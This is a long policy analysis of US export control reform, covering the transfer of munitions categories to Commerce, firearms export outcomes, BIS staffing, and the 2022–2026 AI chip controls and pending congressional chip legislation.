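The administration changed the lists a few categories at a time, usually in five steps:

1. A team led by the Defense Department reviewed a munitions category.
2. State proposed a shorter version of it, and Commerce proposed entries for the items that would leave.
3. Companies commented, and the departments revised their drafts.
4. State notified the congressional committees and waited the required 30 days.
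5. The departments published matching final rules, which usually took effect about six months later.

The rules had to match because otherwise a part could end up on both lists or neither. Brian Nilsson, a State Department official, later testified that the administration prioritized the categories that most affected how well American and allied forces could work together. Aircraft came first. Commerce proposed its aircraft entries in November 2011, published the final rule in April 2013 and brought it into force that October.

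Companies needed the delay to reclassify their products, change their databases and retrain staff. They had asked for anything from 120 days to four years, and BIS settled on 180 days. It accepted licence applications for the transferred items as soon as it published the final rule, but held any it finished processing early until the rule took effect. Companies could keep using existing State Department licences under transition rules.

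The comments showed that once spare parts moved to Commerce, a company shipping them with a munitions item would have needed two licences instead of one from State. Gates had made the same complaint about the old system. In March 2013 Obama signed an order letting State license Commerce items for use in or with munitions covered by the same approval.

The first final rules took longer than Gates had hoped, and the rest fell further behind schedule. In April 2013 the Department of State revised four munitions categories, and the administration planned to finish the other 17 by the end of the year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Initial Implementation of Export Controls Reform* (2013). The administration finished only four of those 17 by then.

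| Final rules published | Munitions categories revised | Main effective date |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2013 | Aircraft (VIII), classified articles (XVII), gas turbine engines (XIX), articles not listed elsewhere (XXI) | October 15, 2013 |
| July 8, 2013 | Warships (VI), military vehicles (VII), materials and miscellaneous equipment (XIII), submersibles (XX) | January 6, 2014 |
| January 2, 2014 | Missiles, rockets and bombs (IV), explosives (V), training equipment (IX), protective equipment (X), nuclear weapons-related articles (XVI) | July 1, 2014 |
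| May 13, 2014 | Spacecraft (XV) | November 10, 2014 |
| July 1, 2014 | Military electronics (XI) | December 30, 2014 |
| July 28, 2016 | Chemical and biological agents (XIV), directed-energy weapons (XVIII) | December 31, 2016 |
| October 12, 2016 | Fire control, imaging and guidance equipment (XII) | December 31, 2016 |

The remaining three categories, which cover firearms, artillery and ammunition, did not change until 2020.

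## What the list reform achieved, what it left undone and whether it lasted

The list reform greatly reduced the number of licences that American exporters needed, but it did not create the single agency or single list that Gates had proposed. Its transfers of items to Commerce have survived three later administrations, though officials have several times changed how strictly Commerce controls those items.

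### Fewer licence applications

In the munitions categories that officials rewrote, average monthly applications to the State Department fell by 55%, from 4,308 to 1,928, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing under Export Control Reform* (2017). Satellite applications fell most, by 83%. Aircraft and engine applications fell by 66%, according to the bureau's *The First Transition Rule* (2016). Applications for missiles, explosives and related equipment fell by only 36%, according to its *The Third Transition Rule* (2016). The smaller drop suggests that State kept more of the items in those categories.

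Some of this work moved to Commerce. In the 13 months to June 2017, BIS approved an average of 1,148 licences a month for transferred items, about half the drop in applications to State. The other sales may have needed no licence, qualified for an exception or shared a licence, since Commerce lets one licence cover several buyers.

Fergusson and colleagues compare the two agencies over a longer period, from 2010 to 2018. State's caseload fell by 56% while Commerce's rose by 55%. Their combined caseload fell by about a third, from 104,133 applications to 71,294. Some of that change could reflect demand for American arms rather than the new rules.

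Exporters also had fewer doubts about which agency controlled a product. GAO found that BIS reviewed 1,203 requests to settle that question in 2013 and 191 in 2023. The 2013 figure was high, however, because companies were then reclassifying their products under the new rules.

Exporters at first used Strategic Trade Authorization, the exception for close allies, less than officials had hoped. They made more than 61,000 shipments of 600 series items in the first year, worth about $2.1 billion, according to the National Law Review's *Bulletin* (2014). The exception ranked fourth among the authorisations they used, behind ordinary Commerce licences, State licences and licence-free sales to Canada.

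The licences that BIS approved for transferred items between October 2013 and June 2017 were worth much more, $121.7 billion. That figure greatly overstates actual exports, because companies often get permission to export more than they ship. In fiscal years 2021–2023, for example, Commerce approved $12.2 billion in firearms licences, while companies exported about $1 billion of the guns themselves, though the licences also covered parts and sights.

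None of these counts measures how long companies waited for a decision. A company that no longer needs a licence avoids the wait entirely, but one that now applies to Commerce instead of State may wait almost as long as before.

The counts also cannot show whether the reform improved security. BIS denied 190 of 48,903 applications for transferred items, but a low denial rate could mean that the buyers were safe or that the reviews were lax. Gates predicted that officials would examine dangerous cases more closely. Testing that prediction would require evidence on how thoroughly they reviewed those cases and how often military parts reached the wrong buyers.

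### The four goals

Fergusson and colleagues conclude that the initiative "arguably did not achieve" its four goals, although it significantly changed the control lists, the coordination of enforcement and the computer systems.

| Goal | What officials did | What remained separate |
|---|---|---|
| One licensing agency | Announced plans in June 2010 for an independent agency with cabinet members as its board | State, Commerce and the Treasury still issue their own licences |
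| One control list | Rewrote the munitions list and brought definitions closer together | Both lists remain, without the planned tiers |
| One agency to coordinate enforcement | Opened a coordination centre in the Department of Homeland Security in 2012 | Commerce and Homeland Security kept their own investigators |
| One computer system | Began sharing applications through a Defense Department database and combined the government's lists of restricted buyers | BIS still processes applications in a system of its own |

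The enforcement goal came closest to being met, because Gates had asked for one agency to coordinate investigations and the new centre does that. But according to the Congressional Research Service, GAO reported in 2019 that the centre had still not settled its procedures for working with the intelligence agencies.

Creating the single agency would have required a new law, because Congress would have had to take licensing powers from three departments and decide which rules the agency would apply. Merging the lists would also have required a statute. The Arms Export Control Act requires manufacturers to register and the government to notify Congress of large sales, but the dual-use law had no equivalent for most goods, so Congress would have had to specify which items on a merged list still carried those duties.

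The division of work in Congress made a merger harder. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles dual-use controls and the Foreign Relations Committee handles arms exports, so one would have had to give up authority or both would have had to share it. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the administration never made a specific proposal for the committees to consider.

### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

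In August 2018, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which replaced the lapsed dual-use statute but left the munitions law unchanged, so the two control systems remained separate.

The act gave Commerce's regulations a permanent legal basis, so they no longer depended on a president's declaration of a national emergency. It kept the existing rules in force until officials changed them. Those rules included the reform's 600 series, its "specially designed" test and its exception for allies. The act also gave a statutory basis to the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that generally need a licence to receive American goods.

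Congress made the powers permanent but not the individual controls, so BIS can still move an item to a stricter entry, end an exception or remove a control.

Section 1758 added a requirement that Commerce, Defense, State and Energy identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. BIS must then seek public comments, require a licence to export these technologies at least to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and ask other governments to adopt matching controls.

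In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 fields, including artificial intelligence, quantum technology and robotics. Companies urged it to keep any controls narrow, and it controlled individual products rather than whole fields. One early control, in January 2020, covered software for automatically analysing geospatial images. BIS placed the software in the temporary 0Y521 series, which the reform had created. Some members of Congress complained that BIS was identifying too few technologies and doing so too slowly.

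Other provisions made approvals harder. BIS must deny a licence if the export would significantly harm the American defence industry. If the reviewing departments disagree about a licence for commercial satellites, some jet engine technology or emerging technologies, a majority of them must now support approval. Previously, Commerce could approve a licence over the others' objections.

The first Trump administration soon used the Commerce system to tighten controls on China. In April 2020 it ended a licence exception for civilian buyers in China and more than 20 other countries, and it widened the controls on sales to military users. Later administrations have used the 2018 act, which secured the reform's easier rules for allies, to support much stricter rules for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the act as the authority for its suspended rule on affiliates of blacklisted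 companies, and its AI chip rules also rest on the act.

### Objections to the transfers

Critics worried that Commerce would check buyers less carefully than State, whose staff include regional and human rights specialists. Supporters replied that State and Defense can review Commerce applications too. The Defense Department had declined to review firearms applications when State issued the licences, and began doing so only after the transfer to Commerce.

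But State did not always review applications carefully when it had the opportunity. GAO found that State had told Commerce in 2020 not to send it certain firearms applications for 47 countries. Seven of those countries were on a 2023 list, made by State's human rights bureau, of countries needing extra scrutiny. Officials in the bureaus that might have reviewed the applications did not know about these instructions. In a couple of other cases, a bureau would have recommended denial but missed a deadline it did not know about, and Commerce approved the licences.

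Congress also stopped receiving notice of some sales. State must notify Congress before licensing a commercial firearms sale of $1 million or more, but Commerce has no such duty for the guns moved to its control. This objection applies more to firearms than to the earlier transfers, because the reform kept notices for major military equipment in the 600 series. The 2018 act separately ended a requirement for annual reports to Congress justifying foreign policy controls.

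A third concern was that prosecutions would become harder. An exporter accused of shipping a military part without permission could argue that the "specially designed" test released it or that an exception applied. The old system had a similar weakness, as Gates's example of the missile material showed. The maximum criminal penalty is the same under both laws, 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The 2018 act gave Commerce's agents more power to investigate, including through undercover operations, but that does not make a complicated rule easier to explain to a jury.

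### Firearms after the transfer

The firearms transfer, the most contested part of the reform, provides the best evidence on these objections. The Obama administration had left the firearms categories unchanged. In May 2018, the Trump administration proposed moving many of the guns in them to Commerce.

In February 2019 Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, placed a hold on the notice to Congress. Under an informal arrangement, the executive branch waits when a member objects. Menendez objected that Congress would no longer be notified of sales, and he feared that people could freely publish files for 3D-printing guns. He did not place another hold when the departments issued their final rules in January 2020.

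The rules took effect on March 9, 2020. They gave Commerce control over exports of most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms up to .50 calibre and left fully automatic weapons with State. Manufacturers of the transferred guns no longer had to register with State or pay its fees.

Three days before the transfer, a federal district court had blocked the part that covered files for 3D-printing guns, so State kept control of those files. The Ninth Circuit appeals court later lifted the order, holding that Congress had barred judges from reviewing the decision to transfer them, much as Judge Richey had ruled in Philip Karn's encryption case. The files moved to Commerce in May 2021 and remained controlled, because Commerce's rules cover such files even after publication.

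In a February 2025 report, GAO compared exports of these firearms in fiscal years 2017–2019 with those in 2021–2023. It left out 2020 because the transfer took place that year. The figures are in 2023 dollars and exclude sales through the government's own arms programme.

| Exports | 2017–2019 | 2021–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | $960 million | $1.03 billion | +7% |
| To resellers | $590 million | $705 million | +20% |
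| To foreign governments | $202 million | $159 million | −21% |
| To 36 countries at high risk of diversion or misuse | $63 million | $101 million | +60% |

The high-risk countries accounted for a tenth of exports in the later period but more than half of the growth. Sales to Pakistan rose from $1.1 million to $16.6 million, and sales to Guatemala more than doubled to $22.9 million.

This comparison does not prove that the transfer caused the increase, because GAO had no comparison group of similar goods that stayed with State, and demand could have changed for other reasons. GAO also could not perfectly separate automatic weapons from the rest in its trade data. Still, the growth went disproportionately to the countries and private buyers that Commerce itself later worried about.

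Commerce approved 94% of the firearms applications it decided, compared with 82% at State before the transfer. These rates are not directly comparable, because State's figures included automatic weapons and silencers. State's checks on buyers equalled 1.2% of applications and Commerce's a similar 1.6%, but 73% of State's checks were favourable, compared with 92% of Commerce's. Commerce may have had more reliable buyers, or it may have checked in easier places. Africa was one of State's three main regions for checks, while Commerce's three included Europe and Eurasia instead.

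The clearest weakness was monitoring after the sale. BIS had 11 posts abroad for export control officers, which did not cover 26 of the 36 high-risk countries. Most of Latin America and Africa had no coverage. BIS officials had recognised the trafficking risk in Latin America by 2018, but the bureau did not ask for posts in Central and South America until its fiscal 2025 budget request.

Where BIS had no officers of its own, it sent agents from the United States or asked diplomats to help, including trade officers whose main job is to promote American exports. The Reagan administration had separated export licensing from trade promotion in 1985. In 11 of the 14 firearms checks that trade officers carried out in 2021–2023, the officer was also responsible for recruiting foreign businesses to attend an American gun show. Twice, an officer registered the buyers for the show while checking them.

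In 2023 an assassin killed a presidential candidate in Ecuador with a gun that Commerce had licensed for export to Peru. That October, after finding several cases of diversion, Commerce stopped issuing new licences for many firearms sales to private buyers. Under new rules in spring 2024, Commerce would by default deny licences for sales to private buyers in the 36 countries, and it revoked existing licences for such sales. It also cut the normal life of a firearms licence from four years to one and required more documents.

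In September 2025 the second Trump administration rescinded most of the 2024 rule, including the presumption of denial. In under two years, private buyers in the 36 countries had gone from ordinary licence reviews to near-certain refusal and back, while the guns stayed on the same list. In November 2026 another firearms product, suppressors, moved to Commerce.

### Whether BIS can do the work

The capacity problem extends beyond monitoring. GAO reports that BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects communications technology in the United States, and most of the rest went to enforcement.

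The number of positions in the part of BIS that reviews licences barely changed between 2013 and 2023, while the applications it processed rose by 53%, from 24,782 to 37,943. Applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174, though some of those staff write rules instead of reviewing licences. The bureau has not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016, and it stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017.

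The unfinished computer system adds to the work. BIS keeps some of its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few reviewers in other departments can open. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the formal dispute process, because BIS would then share more information.

More recent complaints come from companies that trade with China. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), 66% of companies reported licences pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years. Most said that similar applications had taken one to three months before the current administration. The council represents companies that want faster approvals. Staffing alone probably does not explain the delays, because the number of licensing positions had been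 flat for years before they began. Officials may also be holding some applications for policy reasons.

*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes BIS as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. The reform made that engagement more important, because companies must now apply the "specially designed" test themselves and can face penalties if they get it wrong.

### Whether any item moved back

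State has not taken back any whole munitions category that the reform moved to Commerce. The closest it came was a correction in July 2015, when it temporarily reworded its military electronics category because exporters might have thought the new text released certain software for analysing intelligence. State said it had never meant to give up control of that software.

Moving an item back to the munitions list would be legally simple, since State can add items without notifying Congress first. But manufacturers would have to register with State again, and foreign companies that had built the parts into their products would face the see-through rule. BIS could get much of the same effect by tightening its own licensing policy. The Biden administration did this for firearms in 2024, and left them on Commerce's list even after guns had reached the wrong buyers.

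## AI chip controls, from agency rule toward statute

Between 2022 and 2026 the US government tightened or loosened its export controls on AI chips at least eleven times, by rule, letter, licence and press release, without a vote in Congress. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put some of the controls into the annual defence bill. If the bill becomes law, the President will lose part of his power to approve chip sales to China, as Clinton lost his discretion over satellite export controls in 1998.

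### Eleven changes without a vote

| Date | Instrument | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD | Tightened: their best data-centre chips need licences for China |
| October 7, 2022 | Interim final rule | Tightened: the requirement covers every company |
| October 2023 | Interim final rule | Tightened: new performance limits and more countries |
| October 2, 2024 | Rule | Loosened: approved foreign data centres can receive chips without individual licences |
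| December 2024 and January 2025 | Interim final rules | Tightened: controls on high-speed memory, and checks on who orders chips from contract manufacturers |
| January 15, 2025 | Interim final rule | Tightened: the AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing worldwide |
| April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | Tightened: the H20 chip needs a licence for China |
| May 13, 2025 | Press release | Loosened: BIS will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
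| July and August 2025 | Licences | Loosened: Nvidia can sell the H20 to China again |
| January 15, 2026 | Final rule | Loosened: BIS reviews H200 sales to China case by case |
| November 19, 2026 | Interim final rule | Tightened: controls on remote access and five more countries. Also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Two of the four loosening steps changed no published regulation.

The first controls covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reduced the data exchange rate of two of its products below that speed and kept selling them in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data exchange rate from the criteria.

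BIS now relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance relative to their silicon area.

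Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 limit for a chip of its density. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps a chip run a trained model, so it was more useful than one would expect from its TPP. BIS restricted it by letter in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the company said officials had promised it licences. In August, Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales, although the 2018 Act bars fees for licence applications.

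The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them between August and October 2025.

### The rule that BIS stopped enforcing

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then eased the requirement depending on the buyer. Eighteen close partners could receive chips with few limits. Most other countries faced national quotas of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, unless the buyer had special approval. Licence applications for countries under a US arms embargo were almost certain to be denied. The rule also created a control on model weights.

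Small orders did not count towards the quotas. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, an exception let a company ship up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year to any one recipient.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the head of BIS told his staff not to enforce the rule, Reed Smith (2025) reported. BIS promised a replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

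The published text therefore stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS disowned it, and companies had to decide how much risk to take by ignoring it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the press release was itself a rule that Congress could review. GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), in May 2026, six months before BIS removed the text.

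The November 2026 repeal was partial. BIS kept an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for these chips.

### Selling the H200 to China

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The Department of Commerce had presumed that it would deny such sales, but the next month it began reviewing them case by case if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, qualifies for this review. Nvidia's B200, part of its newer Blackwell generation, does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

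The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Shipments to China and Macau are no more than half of those to American customers.
- The sale does not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer screens remote users, and the exporter lists those linked to China, Russia and six other places.

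The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States before going to China. BIS still presumes denial for direct shipments to China from other countries and for sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

BIS estimated that the change would bring about 100 more licence applications a year. The applications were few but large, covering about 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, of which the government approved 880,000, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). If those were all H200s, the servers holding them would draw more than a gigawatt. But approvals exceed actual exports, as they did for military parts. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed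 H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

### The Megaspeed case

BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not buy by renting access to them in another country, such as Malaysia.

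Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) collects the main press reports. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, and the *Financial Times* reported that it had rented chips to Chinese companies. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the company was also suspected of smuggling chips into China.

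The case became a political scandal in November 2026. *The New York Times* reported that the US government suspected a Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with her. Huang left his post but had returned by early December. Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

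*The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to trace links between Megaspeed and past Chinese state investment. Chinese universities on a US blacklist had also obtained Nvidia chips, according to records described in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

The reports describe chip smuggling into China, which was already illegal, and chip rentals to Chinese companies abroad, which were legal under BIS's own opinions. The smuggling called for enforcement of existing rules, but stopping the rentals required a new one.

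### The November 2026 rule

In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea, since officials had been working on remote access for some time and Wiley described the rule as long awaited. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, which surprised people who follow BIS. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

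The rule controls the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

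An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so a data centre that provides 758 of them reaches the threshold of 12,000,000. That is about 95 standard servers, which together draw roughly a megawatt. With B200s, the threshold is about 333 chips. The threshold is less than half the annual allowance for a single buyer under the AI Diffusion Rule, and far below the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train leading models.

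If a Japanese operator rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, the total is about 11.1 million TPP and this control does not apply. If the customer later wants 800, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, even though the chips have been in Japan for a year and someone else exported them. Splitting the 800 between two sites does not remove the licence requirement if the operator networks the sites to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, which would let it serve a finished model to many users but would be a poor way to train a large one.

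Operators that were already providing more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also removes the *de minimis* allowance for these chips, so a chip built into a foreign server is still subject to US export controls. Satellite makers faced the same restriction under the see-through rule.

BIS separately added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also restored earlier requirements for countries that the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide system had covered. In addition, it made it harder for a contract manufacturer to show that a chip ordered by an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip.

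Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable" because they bear on whether those rentals were legal. Chinese companies had expected restrictions. Four days before the rule's public filing, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that they were hurrying to secure chips.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

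The executive branch can change all of these rules again without Congress, and members of both parties wanted to limit that power. In April 2026, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. In July, it and two other bills became part of the Senate version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to *Tech* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks's office.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had accepted all three the day before. He was the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed. Congress had not yet released the final text, voted on it or sent it to the President.

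The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it now also addresses remote access. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing ban, so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

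The three bills had been in the Senate's version for almost four months when the Megaspeed scandal broke, so the scandal did not start this legislation, but it may have weakened the opposition. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. On December 3, 2026, Huang told senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

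The controls still have opponents. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should leave the chip provisions out to avoid harming the industry. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains.

### Who could lift the ban

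The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, sorts chips into two groups. Commerce would have to deny every licence for a "restricted" chip, which includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the limit BIS chose in January. The restricted group also includes weaker chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, generally from a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia therefore could not export a new H20-style chip designed to fall just under the higher limit.

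The H200 belongs to the second group, "covered" chips. The H20 would be covered too, because the bill adds a test for memory speed. Commerce could license covered chips, but only 30 days after sending Congress the application and certifying, among other things, that the buyer would not support China's military. The bill would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

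The ban on restricted chips has no expiry date and no presidential waiver. But 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress, Commerce could change the technical limits. It would have to find that the change did not harm national security, consult two congressional committees at least 30 days in advance, and win a majority vote in the interagency committee that handles export licences.

In July, Senate leaders shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. If they did so by shortening that waiting period, officials could loosen the ban after 18 months, but it would stay in force until they did. The April version also sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would decide when the waiting period began. The final text may differ on any of these points.

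The vote is a limited safeguard because every department on the committee answers to the President, and the White House showed in November that it could direct a chip rule itself. The 2018 Act also exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary court review. During the waiting period, though, only a new act of Congress could lift the ban.

The April version of the bill has no special procedure for Congress to block sales of covered chips during the 30-day notice period, so Congress would have to pass a law, which the President could veto. Some press reports nonetheless describe the bill as letting Congress block sales during that period. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes an earlier House version as giving Congress ultimate control.

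The 1998 satellite law was stricter in several ways:

| | Satellites, 1998 | AI chips, April 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Every satellite, whatever it can do | Data-centre chips above numerical limits |
| Destinations | All countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and others that State may add |
| Presidential waiver of the restriction | None | None |
| Who can loosen it | Congress | Officials after a waiting period, or Congress |

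The bill would let approved American companies send covered chips without a licence to their own foreign data centres, except in embargoed countries. The satellite law did not exempt allied buyers from basic licensing in this way.

The politics also differ. Clinton called the satellite transfer unnecessary, whereas Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who leads the chip bill, says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the bill reinforces Trump's own restrictions. That is accurate for Blackwell chips, which the January rule left under a presumption of denial, but less so for the H200, because the bill would cancel licences that Trump's administration had granted.

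### An earlier limit on computing power

Congress has legislated on computer exports before, and that law is a closer precedent for chip controls than the satellite law. In the 1990s the government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, a predecessor of TPP. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, or above 7,000 to a civilian one, in about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

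Two American companies then turned out to have supplied computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. In the NDAA for fiscal 1998, Congress required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, and gave officials ten days to object. The President could raise the 2,000 limit, but only 180 days after explaining the change to Congress.

Ordinary products soon reached the limits. In 1999, Apple advertised a new desktop computer as one the US government classed as a weapon. That July, Clinton announced a higher notification limit of 6,500 MTOPS. It took effect in January 2000, and about a week later he announced another increase, to 12,500. He raised it to 28,000 that August and to 85,000 in January 2001. President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later. The five increases took two and a half years and left the limit 95 times higher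 than it was before the first. Congress had also cut the waiting period to 60 days.

The law let the President change the limit, so computers did not stay under the same restrictions for years, as satellites did under the satellite law. But each increase took effect only after a six-month wait, and computers improved so quickly that the new limit was out of date almost as soon as it applied.

AI chips are improving quickly too. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, and the B200, announced in 2024, has about seven times that. BIS has kept the main limit at 4,800 since 2023, but in 2026, when the H200 was a generation behind, it agreed to consider sales to China of chips with a TPP of up to 21,000. This resembles the increases of the 1990s, although BIS changed its licensing policy instead of raising the limit.

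A fixed limit of 4,800 for new chips would cover a growing share of Nvidia's products. Gaming cards have already passed it, and in 2023 Nvidia had to make a slower version of one for China. The bill avoids part of this problem by excluding chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

One argument against raising the limit automatically is that it can still restrict China's computing power after the chips it covers are no longer advanced, if China cannot make or buy enough of them. In the 1990s, by contrast, foreign buyers could get fast computers from many suppliers or link slower ones together.

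### Whether China has an alternative

Foreign availability was a strong argument against the satellite and encryption controls, because foreign suppliers already sold comparable products. China's main alternative to US AI chips is Huawei, a Chinese technology company that designs its own chips but does not yet seem able to make enough of them.

The main sign of a shortage is Chinese demand for American chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Both estimates could be far off because the participants hide the trade. But companies would have little reason to smuggle chips, or to rent them abroad, if they could easily buy equivalents at home.

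If these estimates are right and nearly half of China's computing power comes through smuggling and rental, the controls have been far less effective than their text suggests. That is a stronger argument for better enforcement and limits on remote access than for decontrol, because the same evidence suggests that China still depends on American chips.

Foreign availability could change within a few years. Huawei's output depends on how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make, and that depends partly on equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act is an attempt to keep that equipment out of China. The United States had no comparable way to stop Europe from building satellites.

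### Helping Chinese rivals or keeping a lead

Huang has long argued that the controls help Nvidia's competitors. He said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Chinese developers who can't count on Nvidia have more reason to write software for Huawei's chips, and their purchases fund the next generation of those chips. Nvidia loses revenue it could spend on research. If Huawei later has chips to spare, it could sell them in Malaysia or Brazil to buyers who don't want to wait for an American licence.

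The satellite case gives this argument some support, because European companies developed some parts partly to avoid American rules. But government funding also helped European satellite makers, and it is helping Chinese chip makers. China began funding its chip industry heavily in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. Its government also discouraged purchases of the H20 even after the United States allowed them. Selling more chips might therefore slow Huawei's growth without ending China's effort to replace Nvidia. The AI OVERWATCH Act would order officials to study this question in the same strategy that sets the timing of the ban.

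Supporters of the controls argue that computing power determines how many large models a country can train and how many people can use them. On this view, a chip sold to China adds to its AI capacity immediately, while the extra demand that controls create for Huawei's chips adds capacity only as fast as Chinese factories can expand. The 880,000 chips approved by May 2026 would be a large addition for a country whose companies were smuggling and renting chips because they could not buy enough.

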